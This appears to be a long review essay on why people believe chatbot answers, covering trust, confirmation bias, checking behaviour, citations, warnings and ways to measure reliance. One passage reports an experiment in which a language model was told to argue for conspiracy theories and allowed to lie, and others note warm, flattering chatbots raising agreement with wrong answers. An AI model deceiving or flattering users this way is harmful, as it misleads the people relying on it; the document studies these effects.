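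Accuracy may still have mattered. If the two effects add up, the tie means that eloquence raised users' opinion of the chatbot about as much as its errors lowered it, and a chatbot that was both eloquent and accurate would have done better than either. The tie also doesn't show how large the effects were. If few users knew the books well enough to notice the errors, the errors would have lowered their opinion only slightly, and a small advantage from eloquence would have been enough to make up for them.

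Fluent text may have no such advantage over other well-written text. An Australian experiment, *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than…* (2024), compared ChatGPT's prose with the extracts Google takes from websites to answer searches. It gave 199 people three obscure questions, such as which country exports the most quartz, each with a recommended answer from one of the two sources. When the recommendation was wrong, both versions contained the same false detail. Participants gained five cents for a right answer and lost five for a wrong one, so the experiment measured what they did as well as what they said.

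Participants didn't trust ChatGPT's wording more overall or follow it more often. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but it would probably have detected a large one. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of AI had supplied the answers, so the experiment tested the effect of the prose, not of ChatGPT's reputation.

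### Length and detail

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked whether people can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. These models are now old, but people's reactions to long explanations have probably changed less than the models have. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which give a measure of its confidence that users don't normally see. The researchers compared this measure with the estimates of 301 people, who each read a model's answers to 40 questions and judged how likely each answer was to be right.

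In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from a model, the model's hidden confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the model's ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did not get most of the information about which answers were doubtful.

People also thought the models were right more often than they were, especially on the multiple-choice questions. This is partly because Steyvers and colleagues included many hard questions to get an even spread of the models' hidden confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to asking chatbots easier questions would expect better. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

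In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third kind of response, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. Length therefore almost certainly had an effect, though not necessarily a large one.

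The long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with no explanation, a difference small enough to be chance.

Treating a long answer as more likely to be right may be a reasonable habit that people learned from each other. Suppose people explain an answer in detail 80% of the time when they know it and 40% of the time when they don't. If you think someone has a 60% chance of being right, a detailed explanation should double the odds from 1.5 to 3, which raises the chance to 75%. But if a model writes at length whether or not it is right, length is not evidence that it is right, and your estimate should stay at 60%.

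Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models learn to write long, detailed explanations because developers tune them on people's preferences, and people prefer such explanations. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, it generates whatever explanation best fits that answer, which makes the explanation sound assertive.

Detail can also persuade by giving people more reasons. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models are persuasive because they can present a lot of relevant evidence coherently. But a chatbot asked for enough facts will eventually run out of good ones and have to include worse ones, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

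### Expressed certainty

Steyvers and colleagues also varied whether the model began by stating that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. Each step down in stated certainty lowered people's confidence in the answer, with a Bayes factor above 100 for all three models. People therefore do pay attention to expressions of doubt in a model's response.

To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's hidden confidence, the researchers then kept only the ratings of answers whose wording happened to match. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

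A person can reasonably choose a model's answer even when it is probably wrong. If the model gives its answer to a four-option question a 40% chance of being right, the other three options share the remaining 60%, or 20% each on average. Someone with no knowledge of the subject should therefore pick the model's answer. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. Researchers who record only people's choices will count reliance on an answer as acceptance, even when people don't trust it.

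A general warning, unlike doubt about a particular answer, applies equally to true and false statements. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an older experiment with 419 people, a warning about hallucinations made people rate hallucinated text as less accurate but didn't significantly change their ratings of genuine text. This is a better result than Liao and Sundar got from their warning icon, perhaps because a small icon is easier to ignore or because a warning helps more when people's task is to judge accuracy.

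Kellij and Kerstholt found that a chatbot's statements of uncertainty did not change trust. This need not contradict Steyvers and colleagues, who asked about the chance that a particular answer was right. A hedge can lower belief in an answer without lowering trust in its source, just as patients may not think less of a doctor who admits to being unsure of a diagnosis.

### Do these cues work by raising trust in AI?

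Suppose a chatbot's eloquent reply persuades someone that antibiotics shorten colds. She may trust the chatbot because it is articulate. Or the claim may have felt true because it was easy to take in, without her considering the source at all. Her acceptance of the claim looks the same in both cases.

Similar effects occur without AI. Anderl and colleagues cite research showing that people believe information more when it is easier to process. A larger font or stronger contrast makes text easier to process, though neither is evidence that the author is reliable. Steyvers and colleagues cite a study of peer reviews of scientific papers, in which longer reviews seemed more persuasive even when they contained no more information. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero describe the illusory truth effect, in which merely repeating a statement makes it seem truer. So if people believe a chatbot's answer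 more when it is fluent or long, that alone does not show that they trust AI.

General trust in AI is an even weaker explanation for the results from Anderl and colleagues. Participants rated the encyclopedia the most trustworthy type of source, yet they found the same information more credible when it came from a conversational agent. Removing the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia made no difference. Ease of reading doesn't explain the typed chat's advantage either, because participants found it no easier to process than the encyclopedia entry. The chat did make them feel more as if they were interacting with an intelligent being, with an average rating of about 3.6 out of 7, compared with 2.5 for the encyclopedia. The researchers didn't vary this feeling independently, so it may not be why the chat was more credible.

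Trust could still play a part, because a person who distrusts chatbots in general may trust the one she is using. Liao and Sundar's explanation is of this kind, and researchers could test it. If a conversational manner works only by suppressing a negative assumption about machines, it should not make advice more believable when people think the advice comes from a human. The high ratings for false forum posts are weak evidence against this, but they are a poor test because the username hinted at expertise.

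### Watching a conversation and having one

Many of these results come from people who judged an exchange they took no part in. Anderl and colleagues' participants watched or listened to recordings, and Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's read screenshots. Steyvers and colleagues' participants read answers to questions that someone else had chosen. Liao and Sundar's participants did send a question, but only one, which they picked from a list. Rating how credible a message seems is also different from coming to believe it and acting on it.

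Anderl and colleagues expect a conversational manner to matter more in a real exchange, because people should feel more strongly that they are talking to someone. This is plausible, but people in a real exchange can also raise their own doubts and see how well the chatbot deals with them.

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Average belief in the theory rose substantially when the model argued for it and fell substantially when the model argued against it. Since participants started out uncertain, few can have had a firm belief to protect.

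The researchers also tried telling the model to use only accurate information. It then became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, although participants were still talking with it. This suggests that much of its persuasive power came from the false claims rather than the way it talked. But the instruction may have made the model's tone more cautious, so the experiment doesn't fully separate content from manner. It also doesn't show whether a leaflet with the same false claims would have been as persuasive.

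Participants whose model had argued for the conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose model had argued against it. The model's position was assigned at random, so the conversation must have caused the difference in trust. Perhaps people liked hearing that their suspicions were justified, and agreement may itself be a cue to trust. Shaw and Nave gave their trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so its results may reflect a similar effect.

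## When do people check an answer, and does checking protect them?

Looking up a chatbot's answer could protect users regardless of why they were inclined to believe it. If a chatbot says that antibiotics shorten colds, a reliable source will contradict it, whether the user trusts chatbots or has always believed the claim. But users have to decide to look, and both trust and existing beliefs influence that decision.

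### Checking as a decision

Checking is worth the trouble when the loss a user expects it to prevent is larger than the effort it takes:

q × L > c

Here q is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c is the time or effort a check takes. Suppose a check takes two minutes (c) and always reveals an error, and a mistake takes 30 minutes to fix (L). Checking then saves time on average whenever q is above c/L, which is 2/30, or about 6.7%. A wary user who thinks the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time expects a two-minute check to save three minutes of fixing mistakes, so she checks. A trusting user who thinks it is wrong 2% of the time expects the same check to save only 36 seconds, so he doesn't.

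If the chatbot is in fact wrong 20% of the time, the trusting user loses six minutes on average per unchecked answer, four more than checking would take. Too much suspicion wastes less time in this example, because someone who checks a perfect chatbot loses only two minutes per answer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical analysis of how much time AI saves, likewise recommends erring towards suspicion. It also implies that timing people at work is a poor way to find those who trust too much, since skipping checks makes them faster.

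The trusting user's mistake also tends to last. Suppose both users base their estimates on 50 past answers, in which he knows of one error and she knows of five. Of the next 50 answers, ten are wrong. She checks them all and raises her estimate from 10% to 15%. He checks none and stays at 2%, or drops to 1% if he assumes that every answer was right. If he had checked, his estimate would have risen to 11%, above the threshold, and he would have kept checking. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) builds a similar process into a simulation, where unchecked use teaches people less than checking does and makes them too optimistic. This is an assumption rather than a finding, but it is plausible.

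Bad luck can have the same effect. If the wary user's estimated error rate of 10% is based on only ten answers, six right answers in a row lower it to 1 in 16, or about 6.3%, and she stops checking. A chatbot that is wrong a fifth of the time will start with six right answers in about 26% of cases.

A person's prior belief affects q, as does their trust in the chatbot. In the first section's example, three people trusted a chatbot at 90% and had no confirmation bias. After it told them that antibiotics shorten colds, the believer thought there was a 3% chance that this was wrong, the undecided person 10%, and the doubter 31%. With a threshold of 6.7%, only the believer would skip the check. So people who check unwelcome answers but not welcome ones aren't necessarily biased, although they will still miss more of the errors that suit them.

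Whether people check also depends on how hard checking is and how much a mistake matters. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people rely on AI more when its output is harder to check. Paying participants for accuracy, as in the film experiments, raises the cost of a mistake. As *Counting the Bandages* points out, even a person with an accurate view of the AI would check very little if mistakes hardly mattered. A lack of checking in a low-stakes experiment is therefore weak evidence of too much trust, unless the researchers also vary the stakes or tell people how often the AI is wrong.

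### Who checks

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne recorded what 199 people did when they could check a chatbot's answers. Each person answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google, question the chatbot further, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

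Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked. They were more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but this belief was a poor guide because it led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

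People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources, especially ordinary websites, and more likely to ask further questions of the chatbot that had given the answer. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that participants had before the task. But they measured it afterwards, as Shaw and Nave did, so people who checked may have lost trust because they found errors.

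Money was probably not the reason for checking. Participants were paid £12.50 an hour plus 10p for each correct answer. Even if a participant knew that the chatbot was wrong half the time, a perfect check would earn her only 5p on average, or about 14 seconds of pay. But every page had a search button, and everyone had agreed to let the researchers track their browsing, so participants probably checked more than people usually do.

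In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) argues that people often check a chatbot's answers out of routine, and can do so without distrusting it. In his survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. How much respondents reported double-checking had no detectable correlation with how much they said they trusted the chatbot's answers (0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, and the interval still included zero.

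This is compatible with treating checking as a decision. Someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance of error should still check if a mistake would be more than 20 times as bad as the trouble of checking. Pyae asked about information that people were going to act on, which may have brought important cases to mind. But he measured trust and checking with one question each, and noise in such brief measures tends to hide a relationship. His participants were mostly young students of technical subjects. He also relied on people's own reports, which may overstate how much they check.

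For those reasons, the survey doesn't invalidate the result from the browsing records. But it does mean that checking isn't a safe measure of trust, since people who trust a chatbot could still check its answers out of habit, because the task is high-stakes, or because their employer requires it.

### Whether checking corrects the answer

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, visiting a larger number of ordinary websites was not associated with more accurate answers. This may be partly due to the choice of questions. Web sources conflicted on them, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results. For the mirror question, that answer was Asian elephants, and the right answer was bottlenose dolphins. Many participants said they looked for agreement between sources, so a single page that repeated the chatbot's mistake may have satisfied them. The researchers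 couldn't test this because they recorded which pages people opened but not what those pages said.

Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting a second AI to check an answer, and people who did this more often were more accurate overall. A cautious reader might not rely on this result, because those people may simply have been better at such questions. A given participant was no more accurate on the questions where he opened more AI sources than usual. The advantage was also clear only when the original chatbot was right. When it was wrong and users needed protection, the estimated benefit was small enough to be due to chance.

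Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence that an answer is right if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on has a 94% chance of being right. If the second always repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%. For chatbots that search the same conflicting web pages, the chance is probably somewhere in between.

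The study also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which gave the same facts with emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Warmth didn't detectably change whether people checked. As the last section mentioned, people agreed with wrong answers more when the chatbot was warm. Their odds of agreeing were roughly double, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time if warmth had no effect. The odds of agreeing with a right answer rose nearly as much, to 1.9 times as high, but this only just missed the usual threshold for significance. For right and wrong answers combined, the odds were 1.6 times as high, which also missed the threshold. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong, but the simplest reading is that warmth may make people a little more agreeable towards everything the chatbot tells them.

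Participants who knew more AI terms, such as "hallucination" and "token", were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more. They may have been better at judging what they found. Participants who felt familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the wrong answer, as we would expect if the wrong answers matched things they half-remembered. For example, one question asked which individual man-eating animal had the most victims. The answer was a tigress, but participants may have half-remembered that mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal. But nobody recorded what participants believed before they saw the chatbot's answer.

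Checking worked better when the right answer was easy to find. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine AI-generated answers, of which three were true, three contained subtle falsehoods and three contained obvious ones. Some participants saw only the answers. Others also saw the same three saved Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search themselves, starting from a prefilled query that they could edit. About 91% of the results in both search groups contained a correct answer.

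| Group | True answers | Subtly false | Obviously false | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.65 |
| Fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.98 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 1.14 |

The ratings run from 1 to 5, and the last column shows the average rating of the true answers minus that of the false ones. This gap measures protection better than the ratings of false answers alone, because people who became suspicious of everything would rate false answers lower without being any better at recognising them. The fixed results lowered belief in false answers without changing belief in true ones, so the gap grew by about half. People who searched for themselves also became more confident in the true answers, and their gap was about three quarters larger than that of people without results.

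It is less clear that searching for yourself is better than reading fixed results. The two groups rated false answers almost identically, and the difference between them came entirely from the true ones. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI supplies evidence for its own answer. Alternatively, people who had to run a search may have read the results more carefully. Neither method fully protected people, since both groups still rated the subtle falsehoods above the midpoint of 3.

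Both search groups also ended with a lower opinion of the AI (about 3.3 out of 5) than the group without results (3.55). Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, this is good evidence that seeing the facts lowers people's opinion of the AI that got them wrong. It supports the idea that people who never check miss the evidence that would correct their trust. It also adds to the doubt about the browsing study, where trust came last. The size of the drop is unsurprising, though, because two thirds of the answers were false.

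Many people who accepted the falsehoods without a search evidently lacked the relevant facts, because supplying those facts changed their ratings. If they had mainly been defending existing beliefs, we would expect them to discount the contrary search results. Some may have done so, but the researchers didn't ask what participants believed beforehand.

When people check an answer with their own search, confirmation bias can affect what they find. Someone who believes in antibiotics for colds might type "how antibiotics shorten a cold", open the page that agrees with him, and become more certain of his mistake. Yazan and colleagues cite research in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. If the query and pages are chosen for the user, he can't bias the search, but he can still dismiss results he dislikes. In the experiment by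 Nahar and colleagues, the ready-made query left little room for a biased search, and the results were equally accurate in both groups, so we can't infer that people's everyday searches would protect them equally well.

### Citations that few people open

A citation makes checking faster, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary. Suppose a link cuts the time a check takes from two minutes to 30 seconds. In the earlier example, the threshold falls from 6.7% to about 1.7%. But if seeing the link lowers the user's estimate of the chance of error from 10% to 1%, she will stop checking anyway.

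*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affect trust. The researchers invited 303 people to ask an AI ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant citations, while others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

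People trusted answers more when they had citations, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations increased trust, though less than relevant ones did. This suggests that people were responding partly to the mere presence of a citation. Trusting an answer because it has citations, like trusting one because it is long, works with human writers but can fail with a chatbot, which can attach a citation to anything.

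The researchers used the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. On this view, opening a citation is a sign of low trust. They counted a check whenever a participant moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, and gave those answers lower trust ratings.

Low trust may have led people to check, but checking may also have lowered their trust, because they gave their ratings afterwards. The random citations provide some evidence for the second explanation. Until someone moved the mouse over one, it was a number in brackets that looked the same as a relevant citation. So if random citations reduced trust compared with relevant ones, the difference must have come from the people who looked, unless the groups differed by chance. People who had looked at a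 random citation trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations (7.55 compared with 7.73).

Participants also gave higher ratings to answers about politics. Ding and colleagues suggest that people worded political questions to fit their own views and then liked the replies. If so, confirmation bias partly explains their trust in those answers, but the researchers didn't compare the answers with each person's opinions.

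### Warnings

Reading a warning takes less effort than searching, and early evidence for warnings was promising. In the 2024 study *Fakes of Varying Shades*, a warning lowered belief in false answers but not in true ones. About half of the participants saw a notice beside every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. Their average belief rating for subtle falsehoods was 3.13 out of 5, compared with 3.29 without the notice. For obvious falsehoods, it was 2.30 compared with 2.56. The gap between ratings of true and false answers was 1.29 points with the notice and 1.05 without it, so the notice made people slightly better at telling them apart.

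The warning still gave weak protection. Participants recognised 32% of the subtle falsehoods as inaccurate with it, compared with 25% without it. For obvious falsehoods, the figures were 57% and 48%. The warning also didn't stop people from liking or sharing false answers.

If the warning had worked only by lowering trust in the source, it should have reduced belief in the true answers too. Perhaps it prompted people to compare each answer with what they already knew. This would help them reject a claim that the moon is neon green, but not a false claim about the colour of a turtle in a film they barely remember.

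Later experiments are less encouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI advisers such as customer-service chatbots and medical assistants. It describes a trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong.

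The most informative result on whether trust causes people to accept AI errors comes from Spearing and colleagues. According to the review, they lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced those people as much as before. If general trust were the main reason people accepted the claims, lowering it should have weakened the claims' influence. People may have been persuaded by the content, or they may have forgotten the source when they used the information.

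More specific help seems to work better. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI tended to fail, people caught more of its errors. In the decision described earlier, this raises q only for the answers that warrant it. Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations on their own increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The result for sources doesn't necessarily contradict that of Ding and colleagues, since a source can raise people's trust in general and still expose an error to those who read it.

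Blanchard and colleagues warn that most of these studies measure only whether people relied on an answer. A user who relied on a wrong answer might never have suspected it, might have suspected it but not checked, might have checked but missed the error, or might have found the error and used the answer anyway. When a warning fails, the measured result is the same in all four cases, but each would need a different remedy.

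Some people may never consider checking. The review cites a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Suppose a lawyer needs five minutes to look up a precedent, and would lose 100 hours to a penalty if he cited an invented one. Checking is then worthwhile unless he thinks the chance of error is below one in a thousand. It is hard to believe that every lawyer who filed an invented case had weighed the risk and judged it to be that low.

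It is understandable when customers don't check what a company's own chatbot tells them. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger misleading information, though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible. The passenger was trusting the airline as much as AI, and few people would think to check one part of a company's website against another.

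## How can an experiment separate trust in the AI from confirmation bias?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers recorded people's beliefs only after a chatbot had answered them, which isn't enough to separate trust from confirmation bias. Trust in a source should make its answers more persuasive whether or not they agree with what the user already believed. Confirmation bias makes answers that agree more persuasive than answers that don't, so to detect it, researchers have to know what each user believed beforehand.

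### Recording the first answer

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 people to diagnose eight short descriptions of symptoms. After each participant had picked one of three diagnoses, a recorded AI voice recommended either the same diagnosis or a different one, and the participant chose again. People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the voice disagreed with them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference.

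Switching rates can't show the strong confirmation bias that the researchers infer from this gap, because someone who has just heard that she is right has no reason to switch, biased or not. A biased person discounts contrary advice, so she should switch less often than an unbiased person when the voice disagrees. A switching rate of 45.7% is, if anything, evidence against a severe bias.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also found that confidence rose after agreement and barely moved after disagreement. This looks more like confirmation bias, but an unbiased person can produce much the same pattern. Suppose someone is choosing between two diagnoses, is 60% sure of the first, and thinks the AI is right 75% of the time. If the AI agrees with her, she becomes 82% sure. If it disagrees, her belief in the first diagnosis falls to 33%, so she switches and is 67% sure of the second. Her confidence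 in her current choice rises by 22 points after agreement and by seven after disagreement, although she gives the AI's answer the same weight in both cases. If the researchers had asked for her confidence in her original diagnosis, they would have seen it fall by 27 points after disagreement.

Participants should rate their confidence in their first answer, because confident people are less likely to change their answers even if they have no bias. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra unit of initial confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Bayes' rule predicts an effect in this direction. If the doubters in an experiment are more confident in their first answers than the believers, they will switch less often, and the researchers may mistake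 their confidence for bias.

People also change their minds without any advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people who could answer a second time without consulting a partner changed about 4% of their answers. Other participants, whose AI agreed with them, changed only 0.3%. Agreement therefore prevented nearly all the changes people would otherwise have made, but researchers can detect this effect only by comparison with a control group that received no advice.

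Even when an experiment records beliefs before and after the AI responds, overall percentages can mislead. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants adopted the AI's opposing stance in 21.0% of all cases. In another 28.7%, the AI agreed with them and they became surer of their own stance. These are shares of all responses, so they don't show that agreement is more powerful than disagreement. If the AI agreed more often than it disagreed, it had more chances to reinforce a belief than to reverse one.

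Finally, researchers have to control the chatbot's answers. If participants type their opinions to a sycophantic chatbot, believers and doubters will be reacting to different answers. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues avoided this by scripting a recommendation for every diagnosis and deciding when the voice would agree. Scripted answers are less realistic, since a real chatbot can respond to objections. As a compromise, researchers can let the model converse freely but tell it which side to argue for.

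### Crossing accuracy with agreement

In ordinary use, advice that agrees with a knowledgeable person is more likely to be right. Suppose a user is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a chatbot is right on 90%, with independent errors. The chatbot is then right 97% of the time when the two agree, but only 69% of the time when they disagree. A user who more readily accepts answers that match her own may therefore be doing so because those answers are more likely to be correct, not because she prefers them. To separate agreement from correctness, researchers need known proportions of chatbot answers that are correct and agree with the user, correct and disagree, wrong and agree, and wrong and disagree.

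Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to separating trust in the AI from confirmation bias. They gave students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, that were so hard the students did no better than chance. The researchers then picked four questions that each student had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly. They had the student discuss these questions with a language model that they had told to argue for a particular answer to each. A helpful version of the model argued for the correct answer to all four questions, a mixed version to two, and an unhelpful version to none.

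Every version of the model agreed with the student on two of the four questions and disagreed on the other two. The helpful version agreed where he was right, and the unhelpful version agreed where he was wrong. So he couldn't tell them apart by counting how often they agreed with him. In a fifth conversation, the model always argued against his original answer, and the researchers recorded whether he gave in.

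| Feedback after each conversation | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| No | 90% | 88% | 89% |

The figures are the shares of students who adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation, about a question they had felt unsure of. When students learned the right answer after each conversation, the model's record affected how often they followed it. Without that feedback, they followed a model that had been wrong all four times as often as one that had been right all four times. The two rows come from experiments run at different times, but a third experiment, in which Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random, produced the same contrast.

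This is good evidence about trust, because the AI's record varied while the rate of agreement stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence about confirmation bias, because the fifth answer always contradicted the participant's view and so can't be compared with a fifth answer that supported it.

Researchers who study "appropriate reliance" sort cases in a similar way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures of such reliance, describes a scheme that counts two kinds of success, adopting the AI's answer when it is right and your own was wrong, and keeping your own answer when the AI is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human one.

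For example, a user and an AI disagree on 60 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 40 of them. The user adopts its answer on 30 of those 40, and on 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Her level of reliance is 42/60, or 70%. She gets 38 questions right, compared with an expected 34 if she followed the AI on a random 70% of the questions, so she has some ability to spot its errors. But she would get 40 right by following it every time, so she relies on it too little, even though she accepts 12 of its wrong answers when her own are right.

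These measures exclude cases in which the user and the AI agreed from the start, because the user's choice in those cases doesn't show whether she relied on the AI. That makes sense for measuring reliance, but for confirmation bias it leaves out half of the comparison between agreement and disagreement, including cases in which the AI's agreement makes someone more confident in a mistake. Researchers can detect that effect only by measuring people's confidence as well as their choices.

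### Measuring how far people move

In what Ibrahim and colleagues call the judge-advisor framework, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. When the answer is a number, a common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A judge who first guesses 40, hears 80 from the advisor and settles on 70 has moved 30 of the 40 points towards the advice, so he gave it a weight of 0.75. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice and one means adopting it. The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first guess. If the advisor had said 42 and the judge had moved to 43, the weight would be 1.5. A single weight also doesn't show why the judge moved. If he gives a weight of 0.75 to advice that supports his suspicion and 0.25 to advice against it, the average of 0.5 looks like moderate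 trust, even though he favours advice that agrees with him.

One of Glickman and Sharot's experiments measured trust in an algorithm while excluding confirmation bias. Participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Before seeing the algorithm's estimate, they divided the weight in a joint answer between themselves and the algorithm. They couldn't give more weight to an estimate that agreed with theirs because they hadn't seen it yet. The weights therefore reflected how much they trusted the algorithm in general, compared with themselves.

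When people either accept or reject each answer, signal detection theory measures separately how well they tell true answers from false ones and how readily they accept answers in general. Suppose someone accepts 90% of true answers and 70% of false ones. Converted to z-scores, which are positions on a standard bell curve, these rates are 1.28 and 0.52. The difference between them, called d′, measures the ability to tell true from false. Here it is 0.76, and zero would mean no ability. The criterion, which measures the general readiness to accept, is the average of the two z-scores with its sign reversed, or −0.90. A negative criterion means a leaning towards acceptance, and this is a strong one.

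Leaning towards acceptance isn't necessarily a mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates that a neutral criterion is best when the human and the AI are equally accurate, and that people should accept more advice when the AI is much more accurate than they are. If the source in the example is right 90% of the time, this person correctly accepts or rejects 84% of its answers, so she would do better to accept everything. If it is right only 60% of the time, she is correct on 66% of its answers, so her scepticism improves on the 60% she would get by accepting everything.

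Confirmation bias should appear as a difference in the criterion between answers that agree with a person's views and answers that contradict them. A person might accept 95% of true and 81% of false answers that agree with her views, but 80% of true and 53% of false answers that contradict them. Her d′ is about 0.77 in both cases, while her criterion moves from −1.26 to −0.46. But an unbiased person would also accept answers that agree with her views more often, since she already has some reason to think they are true.

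The log-odds scale deals with this because it accounts for each person's starting belief. As explained in the first section, people who trust a source equally should move by the same amount on this scale when they see the same evidence. The table shows three possible reactions to the same message supporting a claim.

| Group | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
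| Believers | 70% | 85% | +15 | +0.89 |
| Doubters who weigh it fairly | 30% | 50% | +20 | +0.85 |
| Doubters who discount it | 30% | 35% | +5 | +0.23 |

The fair doubters move further than the believers in percentage points, but their log-odds change by almost the same amount. Both groups treat the source as right about 70% of the time, so they trust it and show almost no confirmation bias. The other doubters give the message only about a quarter of the weight that the believers do.

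Before calling that confirmation bias, researchers should show the same doubters a message against the claim. If their belief in the claim falls from 30% to 15%, a change of −0.89 in log-odds, they respond to messages that agree with them as strongly as the believers do and discount only the contrary ones. If it falls only to 25%, a change of −0.25, they discount this source's messages on both sides.

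Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected enough data to see how well this scale describes real people. The DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice. They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person pictured was to be over 21. Participants then received either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" from an AI assistant and could revise their estimates. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

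People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted something they had been nearly certain of. Among those who had put the chance that a person was over 21 at 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI said the person was probably over 21. The AI gave that answer for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so Bayes' rule would have raised the estimate only to about 7%. But people who started at around 45% rose only eight points, to 53%, while Bayes' rule would have raised them to 69%. Once people were more than about 62% sure that someone was over 21, hearing the AI agree hardly changed their estimates.

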